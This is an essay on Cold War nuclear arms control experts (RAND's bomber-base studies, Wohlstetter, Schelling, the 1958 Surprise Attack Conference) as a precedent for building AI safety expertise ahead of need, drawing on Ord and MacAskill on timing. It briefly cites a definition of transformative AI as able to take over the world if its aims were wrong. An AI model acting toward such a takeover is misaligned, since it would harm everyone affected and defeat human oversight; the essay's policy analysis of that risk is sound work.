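# The Cold War arms control experts as a precedent for AI safety expertise

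## The experts, the agreements and the case for building expertise early

Arms control is military cooperation between adversaries to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Economists, physicists, mathematicians and political scientists, mostly in the United States, developed the idea of nuclear arms control after 1946. They worked at universities such as Harvard and MIT, on the committee that advised the White House on science, and at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute funded largely by the Air Force. Some met Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, private meetings that began in 1957. Several then took government posts, and between 1963 and 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements that resembled the experts' earlier proposals. People who want to build expertise in AI safety before it is urgently needed now cite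 this history in support.

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. By the mid-1950s both countries had hydrogen bombs, and in October 1957 the launch of the satellite Sputnik showed that Soviet rockets would soon be able to reach American cities. In October 1962 the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the two governments close to nuclear war. The following June they agreed on a hotline, a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, and in August 1963 they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but permits them underground. Talks about missiles, known as SALT I, began in 1969 and ended in May 1972 with two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against incoming missiles, and the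 SALT interim agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years.

### Strategy without experience

A general who plans for an ordinary war has earlier wars to study. For nuclear war there was almost nothing, since the only case was one country dropping two bombs on another that had none. Nobody had seen a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and nobody could stage one as a trial. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, draws the consequence. Leaders took their expectations of nuclear war, and of how to control it, from causal theories and abstract models, and because the models were technical it was experts who developed them. (Adler, a political scientist, goes further and gives those experts a key role in creating US–Soviet arms control.)

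In 1946, Bernard Brodie and William Borden theorized about nuclear war from the same evidence and reached very different conclusions, and no battle had shown which of them was right. Brodie, a strategist, wrote that the military had so far existed to win wars, and that "from now on, its chief purpose must be to avert them." Borden, in a book published that year, expected a nuclear war that somebody could win. He thought the two sides would fire at military installations and spare each other's cities, because both had cities to lose. Aiming at the other side's weapons was later called counterforce.

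Brodie had in mind deterrence, in which one side prevents an attack by making the other expect to suffer more from retaliation than it could gain. Deterrence therefore depends on what is left after an attack. A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear war, and the most worrying kind aims to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can leave the ground. Suppose a country keeps 100 bombers on ten airfields and its enemy can hit all ten in one morning. Those bombers deter very little, and in a crisis they make things worse. Their owner knows that waiting may mean losing them all, and the enemy knows that the owner is under this pressure to strike first. A second-strike force removes that pressure because it can survive an attack and retaliate. The usual example is nuclear missiles on submarines. If both sides have such a force, neither gains by striking first, even in a crisis.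 Strategists call this strategic stability.

The logic of arms control oddly implies that each side has some reason to want the other side's retaliatory force to be safe. In this it differs from disarmament, which treats reducing or abolishing weapons as the goal itself. An arms controller could count the hotline a success even though it eliminated no missiles. Adler distinguishes the arms controllers from the groups that wanted nuclear abolition, total disarmament or world government. The American peace movement, through the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), had a quite different picture of peace. Still, SANE sometimes helped arms control, and scientists who would have preferred disarmament agreed to back arms control as a temporary measure.

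### Epistemic communities

Political scientists call a group like the arms controllers an epistemic community. The standard definition comes from Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised competence in some domain and "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge" within it. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they have four things in common:

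- values, which give them a reason to act at all;
- causal beliefs, about what produces the problem and which policies would lead to which results;
- standards of validity, by which they judge what counts as knowledge in their field;
- a common policy enterprise, a set of practices directed at the problem in the belief that human welfare will gain from it.

The arms controllers fit this definition reasonably well. They wanted to prevent nuclear war, believed that vulnerable forces invite attack, trusted formal and technical analysis, and worked on measures to make a first strike less tempting. A peace movement fits less well because officials do not usually recognize it as expert, even though it has the values and a policy aim, and so does a physics department, because it has the knowledge but no shared policy project. The arms controllers' fit is not perfect, however. Adler describes the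 American community as several factions that shared common ground against their rivals, which raises the question of how much agreement the definition requires.

Haas also explains how such a group gains influence. When a government faces a problem whose outcome depends on what other governments choose, or whose consequences nobody can fully estimate, it needs an account of how some physical or social process works and what would follow from interfering with it. Raw data and guesses about a rival's intentions will not help it much. Experts supply the account it needs, and by doing so they can change what the government takes its own interests to be. If they then gain positions inside the bureaucracy, their way of seeing the problem may outlast the crisis that brought them in. Haas is clear that the distribution of power among states still limits what experts can achieve. In a companion study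 of the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, John Ikenberry found that expert agreement was possible only in areas outside the political dispute.

According to Haas, networks of specialists emerge and multiply *as* demand for their information arises. If that is generally true, demand produces the expertise and nobody has to build it ahead of time. This is a problem for anyone who cites the arms controllers as a reason to build expertise early. They would have to show that the expertise came before the demand, or that it lagged behind demand long enough to do damage.

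### Why build expertise before anyone asks for it

The argument for acting early is that expertise takes years to build, and a critical period may be over before anyone has built it. A critical period is a time when decisions about a technology have unusually large and lasting effects.

The case for starting early depends on how long it takes to build expertise and how much warning a government gets. Suppose it takes ten years to train a body of specialists and work out proposals that survive criticism, and a government has two years between becoming alarmed and having to decide. The work then has to begin eight years before the alarm, when most people will see no use for it. If the alarm comes fifteen years before the decision, the work can start after the alarm. If the decision is only five years away, the specialists will arrive too late, and the people who would have trained them should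 probably work on the problem directly.

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, written by the philosopher Toby Ord in July 2014, asks when an hour of work against existential risk (human extinction or something comparably permanent) does the most good. One consideration, which Ord calls nearsightedness, favours waiting. More distant threats are harder to understand, so a person who spends a decade on one danger may find that another mattered more, or that others would have done the work anyway. Other considerations favour starting early. Changing course and training are both worth more the sooner they happen, because there is more time left to benefit from them. Ord also thinks that an hour spent on building a movement early could well yield a hundred hours of other people's work later. Finally, some work has what he calls serial depth, meaning that its stages must follow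 one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so extra staff at the end cannot make up for a late start.

Serial depth seems to be the consideration closest to the arms control story, where someone had to work out what stability meant before diplomats could negotiate about it. It is also the consideration Ord was least sure of. He could not tell how many years ahead such work has to start, and the examples he knew from business suggested a couple of years at most.

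His conclusion supports training specialists early less than one might expect. He thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or on finding a better direction had ten times as much. Early on, he mainly wanted general-purpose resources, such as money, political influence and people who could turn to whatever the problem proved to be. Early research on a particular risk could still be worthwhile if it showed whether the risk was credible or gave the subject enough academic standing to attract others. A nuclear strategist of 1955 doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because the strategist's skill was a lasting investment but applied to only one problem.

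William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, considers the same choice in philanthropy. His *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) asks whether longtermists, people especially concerned that the long-run future goes well, should spend their resources now or invest them for their successors to spend. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund is about 17,000 times as large after 200 years. If the return is one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, the fund's share of that economy grows about sevenfold over the same period. Successors may also know more. A longtermist with a 60% chance of choosing well should hand the money to a successor with an 80% chance, other things being equal. MacAskill also counts time spent increasing the number of altruists as investment. *The emerging school of patient longtermism*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000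 Hours, lists a steadily growing movement and career capital as priorities alongside saving money.

Trained people hold their value less well than a fund, though, because they retire and their knowledge can go out of date when the weapons change. The comparison with compound interest therefore fails over two centuries, and the case for training specialists depends on their being needed within a career or so.

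*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes the clearest case that there would be no time to learn. They define an intelligence explosion as a period in which AI speeds up research so much that a century of technological progress takes only a few years. To show how this would affect decisions, they imagine nuclear history happening ten times faster. Three months pass between the start of the Manhattan Project and Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led his brother's government to take a different and far riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want at least some people to have deep knowledge of each challenge they foresee. They argue that much of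 the preparation would waste little if it proved unnecessary, and that people who wait for certainty will start too late.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Wiblin (2026) quotes Ord's nuclear example of how good ideas take time. Someone realised that a country could prove it had destroyed its bombers by sawing them in half where the other side's spy planes would see them. Ord says people think of such things after years on a problem. However, the United States did its major cutting-up of bombers in the 1990s, a generation after SALT I, and one clever idea is weak evidence of how long a field takes to mature.

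### The case for acting now

Time spent training the experts of 2035 can't be spent on this year's problems, and working on those problems may be the better use of it if the present is unusually influential.

MacAskill doubted in 2020 that we live at an unusually influential time. He defines a time's influence as the expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion before we look at any evidence, and he did not think informal arguments about future technology could raise it very far. He added that influence seems to have risen with knowledge. A well-educated European in 1600 might well have believed that witches could summon storms, and would have done better to leave the money to us. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history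 hypothesis*, replied that MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous in important ways, and criticised both arguments.

MacAskill thought the strongest argument against his view was the speed of change. Even 2% annual growth cannot last 10,000 years, because each atom in the galaxy would then have to support 10^19 times today's economy. We therefore live in a rare period of fast growth, and we would expect the critical inventions to appear when technology is changing fast. He also noted that rapid change makes long-term plans harder to keep, perhaps impossible. This counts against training people for a problem that may change before they finish.

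Whether to train specialists depends much less on the comparison with people a million years from now than on whether the critical period will come in the next few years, in a few decades, or not at all. By 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought that an intelligence explosion was more likely than not this century and might well begin within a decade. That strengthens the case for preparing, but it also leaves less time for preparation to help.

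In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord estimated how much value a slow project loses because transformative AI might arrive before the project has an effect. If *p* is the chance of that happening, the project keeps a fraction 1 − *p* of the value it would otherwise have had. By transformative AI he means, roughly, AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its aims were wrong. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The book therefore keeps about 80% of its value, a smaller loss than he used to assume. The same reasoning applies to founding a research field or training students. His median date for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to have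 an effect, it would still be their best option about half the time after accounting for this uncertainty.

Ord also acknowledges the case for urgent work. Fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than will later, so direct work is worth more today, and in some cases that extra value matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Wiblin reports that Ord also grants that work aimed at an early arrival of advanced AI is more concrete. Ord wants a balanced portfolio, with some people on slow projects and others on urgent ones. How large the slow share should be depends on whether experts who prepare in advance change what governments decide. Calculations about timing can't show that, but the Cold War offers some evidence.

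### Three questions for each case

*Did the expertise exist before it was demanded?* The answer depends mostly on when somebody first wrote the idea down, who was paying them, and whether an official had already asked for it. If the experts gained their expertise by working on a study the Air Force commissioned, demand came first, as Haas would expect.

A proposal that resembles a later treaty may not have influenced it. Better evidence that a proposal was used is an adviser in the room, a memorandum that a decision-maker read, or a negotiating position that changed after a briefing.

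*Did it improve the outcome?* Governments can take expert advice and be worse off for it, so evidence that experts had influence doesn't show that they helped. To judge that, we also need some idea of what would have happened without them. The studies that Haas introduces try to work this out by comparing policymakers in one country over time, and by comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. Such comparisons are harder for nuclear arms control because there were only two superpowers, and the outcome everyone most wanted to avoid, a nuclear war between them, never happened.

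## RAND and the bomber-base study, 1946–1960

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the American air forces in the Second World War, wanted civilian scientists to keep working for them after the war. Project RAND (short for research and development) began in 1946 as a division of the Douglas Aircraft Company in Santa Monica, California. Its first assignment was to design a satellite. General Curtis LeMay gave the engineers three weeks because he knew that the Navy had commissioned its own studies. According to RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), a fiftieth-anniversary book of essays by its staff, they finished two days before the Navy's document was done. Few people took much notice until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, when RAND taught a course on space to 400 Air Force and Defense Department officials. RAND had the expertise years before most officials wanted it, but it had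 produced the first report only because a general asked for it.

RAND advised the Air Force on what to buy, which was awkward while it was part of Douglas, an aircraft manufacturer. In 1948 it left Douglas and became an independent non-profit corporation. The Ford Foundation lent it $1 million without interest and guaranteed a private bank loan, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *RAND Corporation*. The Air Force kept paying for its research under an unusually loose contract. RAND's analysts could see secret plans and talk to senior officers, but they did not have to defend Air Force doctrine, and they chose their own subjects as far as possible. At one time hundreds of staff and subcontractors worked on space alone, and nearly 200 researchers contributed to a single satellite study published in 1954.

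The early staff were mostly young, and most knew little about air strategy. The economist Charles Hitch led work on what bombing would do to an economy, and a social science department studied Soviet behaviour and civilian morale. Ed Paxson, who ran the first big study of an air campaign, had the library order Sun Tzu. His colleague Olaf Helmer organised games of Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which neither player can see the other's pieces.

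Bernard Brodie joined RAND in 1951. In the 1946 essay where he wrote that armed forces must now avert wars, he had also concluded that the first step in American security was to guarantee that the country could retaliate after an atomic attack. He had no figures for how many bombers would survive such an attack, or at which airfields. Other people at RAND had supplied those figures by the time his RAND book *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959) brought this thinking to a wide audience.

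### Systems analysis

Wartime operations analysts had mostly studied how to get more out of equipment the armed forces already owned. Paxson wanted to compare whole ways of fighting a future war, including aircraft nobody had built yet, and he called this systems analysis. The analyst fixes a task, lists everything each method of doing it would need, and compares the total costs. A cheap bomber may prove expensive once the analyst adds its refueling tankers, fuel depots, airfield guns and the aircraft the enemy will destroy. The analyst can also fix the budget and ask which method achieves the most.

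RAND's analysis of American air defence, which Ed Barlow led from 1949, needed many kinds of knowledge. Barlow drew a flow chart and appointed experts to each box. They covered the Soviet threat, fighter design, ground radar and more than a dozen other specialities. The team then worked out what would happen under a range of assumptions.

### The question about bases

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help choose sites for new overseas bomber bases. The bombers belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force that would carry out a nuclear attack. Its planners expected enough warning to launch before the Soviets did, so they wanted the sites best suited to a first strike.

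Albert Wohlstetter, then a consultant to RAND's mathematicians, took on the problem with Fred Hoffman, R. J. Lutz and Henry Rowen. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) explains that the force planned for 1956 consisted mainly of about 1,600 medium bombers of the B-47 family. A B-47 could reach a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return, but the nearest American bases were at least 3,300 miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. The Air Force therefore planned to keep about three-quarters of the medium bombers in the United States in peacetime and move practically all of them overseas once war began. The bombers would fly from the overseas bases and return there to wait between raids.

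The team asked what would happen to the bombers while they waited at their bases. A third of the planned overseas operating bases were within reach of Soviet light bombers, and all were within reach of medium bombers. About five-sixths of the overseas bases were less than 100 miles from the sea, where radar coverage was poor. A base near its targets saved fuel but was also near Soviet bombers, so Wohlstetter and his colleagues judged each site by four distances: to the targets, to the best points for entering Soviet air defences, to its supplies, and to the airfields from which the Soviets could attack it.

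They compared four ways of basing the force.

| Basing system | Where the bombers live in wartime | Main difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | Near Soviet territory | Bombers caught on the ground | Second best against a small Soviet attack, much worse against a large one |
| Intermediate overseas bases | Overseas, but farther back | Longer flights, and still too little warning | Worst |
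| Air refuelling | United States | Cost of the tankers | Far more expensive than ground refuelling |
| Ground refuelling | United States, with short stops overseas | Brief exposure during each stop | Best |

### What distance cost

One possible way to protect the bombers was to keep them at home and refuel them in the air, but each additional tanker extended a bomber's range by less than the one before. Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated that a B-47 system would cost three times as much at a radius of 3,600 nautical miles as at its normal radius, five times as much at 4,200 and ten times as much at 5,200. A ground refuelling base, by contrast, added only about 15% to the three-year cost of a bomber wing, excluding the base's defences and any damage to it.

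They then calculated the cost of destroying 80% of a chosen set of Soviet industrial targets in a summer campaign. The air-refuelled force cost 3.2 times as much as the ground-refuelled one, although both used the same aircraft and the same American bases. Refuelling on the ground south of the Soviet Union also let the bombers approach in darkness and forced the Soviets to spread out their fighters. A force coming only over the Arctic would have met those fighters massed in the north.

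But the Air Force had a good reason for wanting the bombers overseas, since shorter flights allowed more raids. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, considered whether a force based overseas could mount more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period. By 1954 the team had concluded that the number of raids mattered less when one atomic bomb could do as much damage as many ordinary raids. Even if each overseas bomber flew twice as often, a force based in the United States would destroy targets faster for the same money, because the overseas force would spend so much on supplies, defences and bombers that never took off.

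### What surprise cost

Bombers in the United States were not safe either. The team estimated that one mass high-altitude raid, using 120 atomic bombs against the defences planned for 1956, could destroy 75–85% of the medium bombers there. With adequate warning, the loss would fall below 20% because crews could fly the aircraft away. But many American bases were too close to the edge of the radar network to get that warning, and evacuation was hardly feasible at most overseas bases.

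Adding guns, fighters and concrete helped up to a point. One package of improvements to the overseas bases raised the cost per bomber bought by 30% but cut the cost per surviving bomber by 35%. The team still did not trust it, because the Soviets could respond with more or bigger bombs.

The RAND team proposed basing the bombers in the United States, well inside the radar network, and using overseas bases only for refuelling. Stops near Soviet territory would last two or three hours. The Air Force would keep more refuelling bases than it needed for the traffic, use them irregularly, and confuse the Soviets with dummy B-47s and feints, so that Soviet bombs would be largely wasted on empty runways.

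At home the team recommended more radar, faster evacuation and an automatic trigger. When the number of unidentified aircraft on the radar network passed a statistical threshold, SAC would evacuate without waiting for the national alert. The threshold could be set low enough to cause two or three evacuations a year, which would serve as practice. The team also wanted SAC to separate its evacuation plan from its attack plan, so that a false alarm would not start the movement towards war. A Soviet officer watching hundreds of bombers take off might still not have been able to tell an evacuation from an attack, which seems a real drawback of the proposal.

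Wohlstetter and his colleagues doubted that the Air Force could destroy the Soviet bombers first and then use its overseas bases safely. Soviet bombers could evacuate too, the Americans did not know where all the Soviet airfields were, and even short-range MiG fighters could reach many of the bases on one-way flights. By the time the bases were safe, the main attack on Soviet industry would be over.

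### What the Air Force adopted

There is some good evidence that decision-makers paid attention. RAND's follow-up study, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), recounts that General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked for faster work in 1952. The team finished its first phase in 1953 and briefed the results "extensively" to the Air Staff (the headquarters in Washington) and several commands. That September, an Air Staff committee completed its own analysis of the RAND study.

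It is harder to tell how far the briefings changed policy. By April 1954, when the full report appeared, the Air Force was already planning to fly some medium bombers from the United States and stage them through overseas bases, which was close to what the team recommended. But the team attributed the revision of the old plan to the growing Soviet stockpile, and the Air Force had always meant to operate its heavy bombers from home. RAND also later cited several other studies that had found SAC open to a devastating attack, including Air Defense Command's February 1953 study of American air defence. The RAND study probably hastened a change that the Air Force would have had to make eventually, and gave it a cheaper method than it might have found alone.

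RAND's later accounts of the study should be read with care. One essay in the anniversary book says the Air Force resisted the recommendations at first, then heeded them around 1960, when Rowen argued for moving the Atlas missile from above-ground launchers into protected silos. The 1954 report called abandoning the overseas bases exorbitantly expensive, and its preferred system needed somewhat fewer tankers than the Air Force had planned. Another essay in the book describes the report poorly, claiming that the bomber plan would have made the Air Force abandon or harden many overseas bases and rely more on aerial tankers.

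The solution was also short-lived, as its authors knew. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) wrote that the defences planned or recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against intercontinental missiles that arrived with essentially no warning. They thought the Soviets might have such missiles by the end of the decade. Their paper, marked for use inside RAND only, is dated 1 February 1954, two months before the bomber study appeared.

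By 1956 RAND had concluded that even the improved plans would not provide an adequate basis for deterrence, because a well-planned surprise attack could still prevent the United States from retaliating on any scale. The new study recommended some fifty measures, including better radar cover to the south, spare airfields for surviving bombers, and shelters against missiles. Together they would cost about 5% of planned spending on SAC and its defence, and less than $60 million of that had to be committed at once. RAND was still making the case on 5 November 1958, when Wakeley briefed planners at SAC headquarters on the costs and benefits of spreading the bombers over civil and other airfields (*Dispersal*, 1958).

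### "The Delicate Balance of Terror"

The public knew little of this until the following winter. Wohlstetter finished a first version of *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) the day after that briefing, and *Foreign Affairs* published the article in January 1959. He seems to have gone public partly out of frustration with the Air Force.

Wohlstetter argued that a country could own thousands of bombs and still be unable to retaliate. He was answering the many people who assumed that neither side would dare to start a war once both had hydrogen bombs. To strike back, a country needs a force it can afford to run safely year after year in peacetime. That force must then survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get through the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and other civil defence. Losses compound from stage to stage.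 For illustration, if a fifth of the bombers survive the attack, half of those get the order and take off, and half of those get through, then 1,000 bombers become 50. Adding bombers to an exposed airfield does little to raise the fraction that survives the attack, so the number of weapons a country has before a war can be misleading.

The classified study of 1956 already contained the core of the argument. RAND argued that a large but unprotected bomber force would invite a Soviet attack, because the Soviets could win only by striking first. It also argued that both sides could protect their forces, and that this protection was the most important source of military stability. The 1954 report had used a different measure, the cost of destroying Soviet industry during a war. In little more than two years, the research had moved from how to fight a nuclear war efficiently to how to prevent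 one, and had arrived at the idea of a second-strike force on which arms control would depend.

RAND's 1956 study argued for protecting the bomber force but carefully took no position on how many bombers the country needed. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a February 1959 response in the Air Force Association's Air & Space Forces Magazine, accepted Wohlstetter's reasoning but used it to argue for a larger force. It concluded that American strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal."

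### The assumed enemy

All these results depend on what the analysts assumed the Soviets could and would do. In the final comparison of 1954, the advanced overseas bases were the second-best system under a Soviet attack with 30 bombs and 200 bombers. Under an attack with 120 bombs and 400 bombers, their cost rose to about that of the air-refuelled force. Nobody at RAND knew which attack was more realistic, and Wohlstetter and colleagues admitted that they did not reliably know what Soviet capabilities would be in 1956.

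They looked for a system that did well in both cases, and found that ground refuelling did. This is a good way to deal with an uncertain number, and it makes the recommendation stronger than a single forecast could. But most of the campaigns they studied targeted Soviet industry. They conceded that overseas bases would have an advantage if the task were to slow an advancing army, because crews could respond faster to a changing battle.

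The larger gap is that the calculations could not show how likely the Soviets were to decide to attack SAC. They took that decision as given and estimated how many bombers would survive. In 1956 RAND defended this cautious assumption with the example of Pearl Harbor. Eleven days before that attack, American staff officers thought the risk was too great for Japan to take, while Japanese planners were arguing over whether their odds were 60–40 or 40–60. Japan attacked even though most of its planners thought the odds were against them.

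The example shows that a government may accept a gamble its enemy thinks absurd, but not that Soviet leaders in the 1950s were looking for a chance to attack. An analyst who assumes they were will find each new weakness urgent, and if estimates of enemy forces are also too high, the government may spend a great deal unnecessarily. RAND tried to avoid overestimating Soviet forces by using figures at or below official estimates. It reasoned that American intelligence had underestimated the Soviets before. By the end of the decade the estimates were too high instead, as in the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead that did not exist.

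RAND taught its clients to be careful with systems analysis. *Analysis for military decisions* (Quade, 2000), a reissue of lectures from the early 1960s, explains the method's weaknesses and possible abuses to people who had to act on its results, and uses the bomber-base study as a case history.

### One customer

RAND's freedom to choose its subjects probably mattered most to this study. The Air Force had asked where to put its bases, and a consultant with a narrower contract might have just listed sites. Haas expected demand to create expertise, and the Air Force did commission the work, but the analysts posed the question that made the study important. They could answer it quickly because RAND had spent five years collecting people and methods. The four authors borrowed from earlier RAND studies of missiles, aircraft and air defence, and colleagues contributed construction costs and flight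 paths.

Access also helped Wohlstetter's team, which visited SAC bases and knew the war plans. James Digby, who worked at RAND for forty years, thought the team's recommendations were credible largely because of the detailed technical work behind them. Colleagues also criticised each other's drafts. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) thank more than thirty of them, including Brodie and the economist Thomas Schelling. But Carl Builder, another long-serving analyst, recalled in the anniversary book that people with new ideas often had to get past hostile specialists and a nervous management before they could argue with the Air Force.

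RAND's management had reason to be nervous, since the Air Force paid for most of its work and could stop people from reading it. In the late 1950s a RAND team studied how a limited nuclear war might be fought in Iran. Its results contradicted the prevailing view that only an all-out intercontinental war was worth planning for, and the Air Staff delayed their release. Secrecy caused problems even when the Air Force liked a study, because civilians outside the government could not check the bomber calculations and the Soviets could not learn from them why the Americans wanted both sides' forces to be safe from attack.

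RAND's dependence on the Air Force probably also influenced which questions it did not pursue. The bomber study took the planned aircraft as given, and the 1956 study left the size of the force alone, which was the part of the budget the Air Force cared about most. An Air Force contractor was also poorly placed to recommend that the country rely on the Navy for retaliation. The Navy's first submarine with Polaris nuclear missiles, which was much harder to find than an airfield, went on patrol in 1960.

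The United States could also carry out the remedies in both studies without Soviet consent. Yet both governments had reason to fear a surprise attack. In November 1958, the month of Wohlstetter's first draft, American and Soviet delegations met in Geneva to discuss ways of preventing one. Several leading RAND analysts contributed to the American work.

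## How arms control became a theory, 1958–1961

On 2 July 1958 the Soviet government proposed a conference of experts on the technical side of surprise attack. The next day John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, asked for help from James Killian, President Eisenhower's science adviser and chair of the President's Science Advisory Committee. Diplomats had been discussing inspection schemes for some years, and in *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Killian* Dulles asked what the United States would gain from them.

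Killian answered a week later, after some of the committee had discussed it for two days. *Letter From Killian to John Foster Dulles* explains why the old schemes would soon stop working. Radar gave a few hours' warning of bombers, and inspectors on Soviet soil might add to that. But an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a shorter-range one about 15, so watching from the air could never give more warning than that. Earlier warning would depend on noticing preparations, such as crews fuelling missiles, but a frightened government might also fuel its missiles as a precaution. Killian thought reliable warning might be possible only if the two sides first agreed to limit their weapons. A missile where the agreement allowed none would be a much clearer signal than a busy airfield.

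Eisenhower asked for a fuller study, and George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist, chaired the group that wrote it. Its members included Jerrold Zacharias, an MIT physicist, Gerard Smith of the State Department, who later led the American delegation at SALT I, and Curtis LeMay, the general who had given RAND three weeks to design a satellite. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) reported on 15 August that inspection alone offered little protection against missiles. The group said an agreement should aim less at lengthening warning time than at making a surprise attack "as unrewarding as possible", which would depend heavily on whether American retaliatory forces could survive. RAND had said much the same in a secret 1956 study.

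The group had only about a month. Zacharias also ran the panel that did the technical analysis, which did not have time to study controls on warheads, the problem of allies, or naval forces. The panel therefore left missile submarines, soon to be the best second-strike force either side had, for later study.

### The Surprise Attack Conference

The conference met in Geneva from 10 November to 18 December 1958, with five countries from each alliance. William C. Foster was the American representative, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1958–1960*. His delegation included Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer from Killian's committee. Albert Wohlstetter came from RAND as an adviser, according to the Online Archive of California's *Albert J. Wohlstetter Biographical Note*. The strategists who had counted surviving bombers were now working on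 the same problem as the scientists who advised the president.

The two sides could not agree on what that problem was. Kistiakowsky's group had warned that the talks were unlikely to achieve much if they dealt only with inspection, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the readiness, position and size of forces out of the discussion, according to a memorandum listed in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. The Western delegations talked about inspection, and the Soviet delegation refused to discuss any monitoring that came without limits on arms. The Soviet Union had a substantive reason to refuse, because it relied on secrecy much more than the United States did. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack had itself seen strong signs that the United States would gain more from inspection, even under a balanced scheme.

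The conference ended without an agreement. Killian's committee then wrote a memorandum on what had gone wrong, which he sent to Christian Herter at the State Department with his *Letter From Killian to Herter*. It listed problems that nobody had solved. An inspector who reports where the bombers are also tells an attacker where to aim, and may do so without giving the defender enough extra warning to make up for it. A comprehensive system seemed to need tens of thousands of staff. (The committee wondered whether inspectors could check a random sample of sites instead, as factories do with their products.)

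The committee had just seen what happened without established expertise, and it concluded that the country was harming itself by gathering a new study group before each conference. It asked for a permanent organisation with a director, a budget, contracts with places such as RAND, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard's Russian Research Center, and conferences that might last a whole summer vacation. A trained staff would then be ready when the Soviets made a serious offer.

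Other officials decided to concentrate on nuclear tests. A State Department document from the period says the government had given more thought to monitoring tests than to any other kind of arms limitation, and cites the trouble at the Surprise Attack Conference as evidence that tests offered the better chance of agreement.

Colin Gray, a strategist quoted in *The emergence of cooperation*, dates modern arms control theory to 1958–60 and credits the strategic studies community with inventing it. The dates seem right for the theory as a whole, but RAND had reached the theory's main idea by 1956, before diplomats wanted it. Nobody had yet turned that idea into proposals that two hostile governments could negotiate about, and when such proposals were needed, they had to be prepared at four months' notice.

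### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Wohlstetter had worked out how to survive an attack. Thomas Schelling, who had worked at RAND and was now at Harvard, wanted to know why two countries that both preferred peace might attack each other anyway. He answered in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with the example of a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may suspect that the other is about to shoot, and that the other suspects the same of him, so one of them fires.

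Some made-up numbers show how this works between countries. Suppose that A and B both keep their bombers on open airfields. Peace is worth 10 to each country, and being struck first is worth −100. Striking first is worth −50 whatever the other side does, because some of the enemy's bombers will still get through. Let *p* be the chance, as A sees it, that B is about to attack. If A waits, it can expect

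10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*.

If A strikes, it gets −50. Striking is therefore better when *p* is greater than 60/110, or about 55%. If A were sure that B would not attack, it would never strike, because 10 is much better than −50.

Now suppose both countries move their weapons to submarines. A country that strikes first would then suffer nearly as much as its victim, so the payoff for striking first falls to −90. The threshold rises to 100/110, or about 91%.

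| Feared chance of attack | Expected value of waiting | Better choice with exposed forces | Better choice with survivable forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | Wait | Wait |
| 40% | −34 | Wait | Wait |
| 60% | −56 | Strike | Wait |
| 95% | −94.5 | Strike | Strike |

The fear is reciprocal because each country's estimate of the chance of attack depends on what it thinks the other one fears. Say that a radar fault leads A to put the chance of an attack by B at 40%, but A decides to wait. B hears about the alarm, cannot tell how seriously A took it, and puts the chance of an attack by A at 60%. If their forces are vulnerable to a first strike, B attacks, although neither country wanted a war. If their forces can survive a first strike, B waits too. A can work this out, so it has less reason to fear B in the first place.

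If B protects its missiles so that they would survive an attack, A has less to gain from attacking. B then has less reason to fear A, which makes A safer.

The same reasoning counts against defending cities. A defence that can't stop a full attack may still stop the few missiles left after a first strike. If such a defence improved the result of striking first to −20 and did nothing else, the threshold would fall to about 27%. It seemed to follow that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet forces, and perhaps not defend American cities even if it could. Most senior officers found this odd, as the historian Marc Trachtenberg writes in a passage that Adler quotes.

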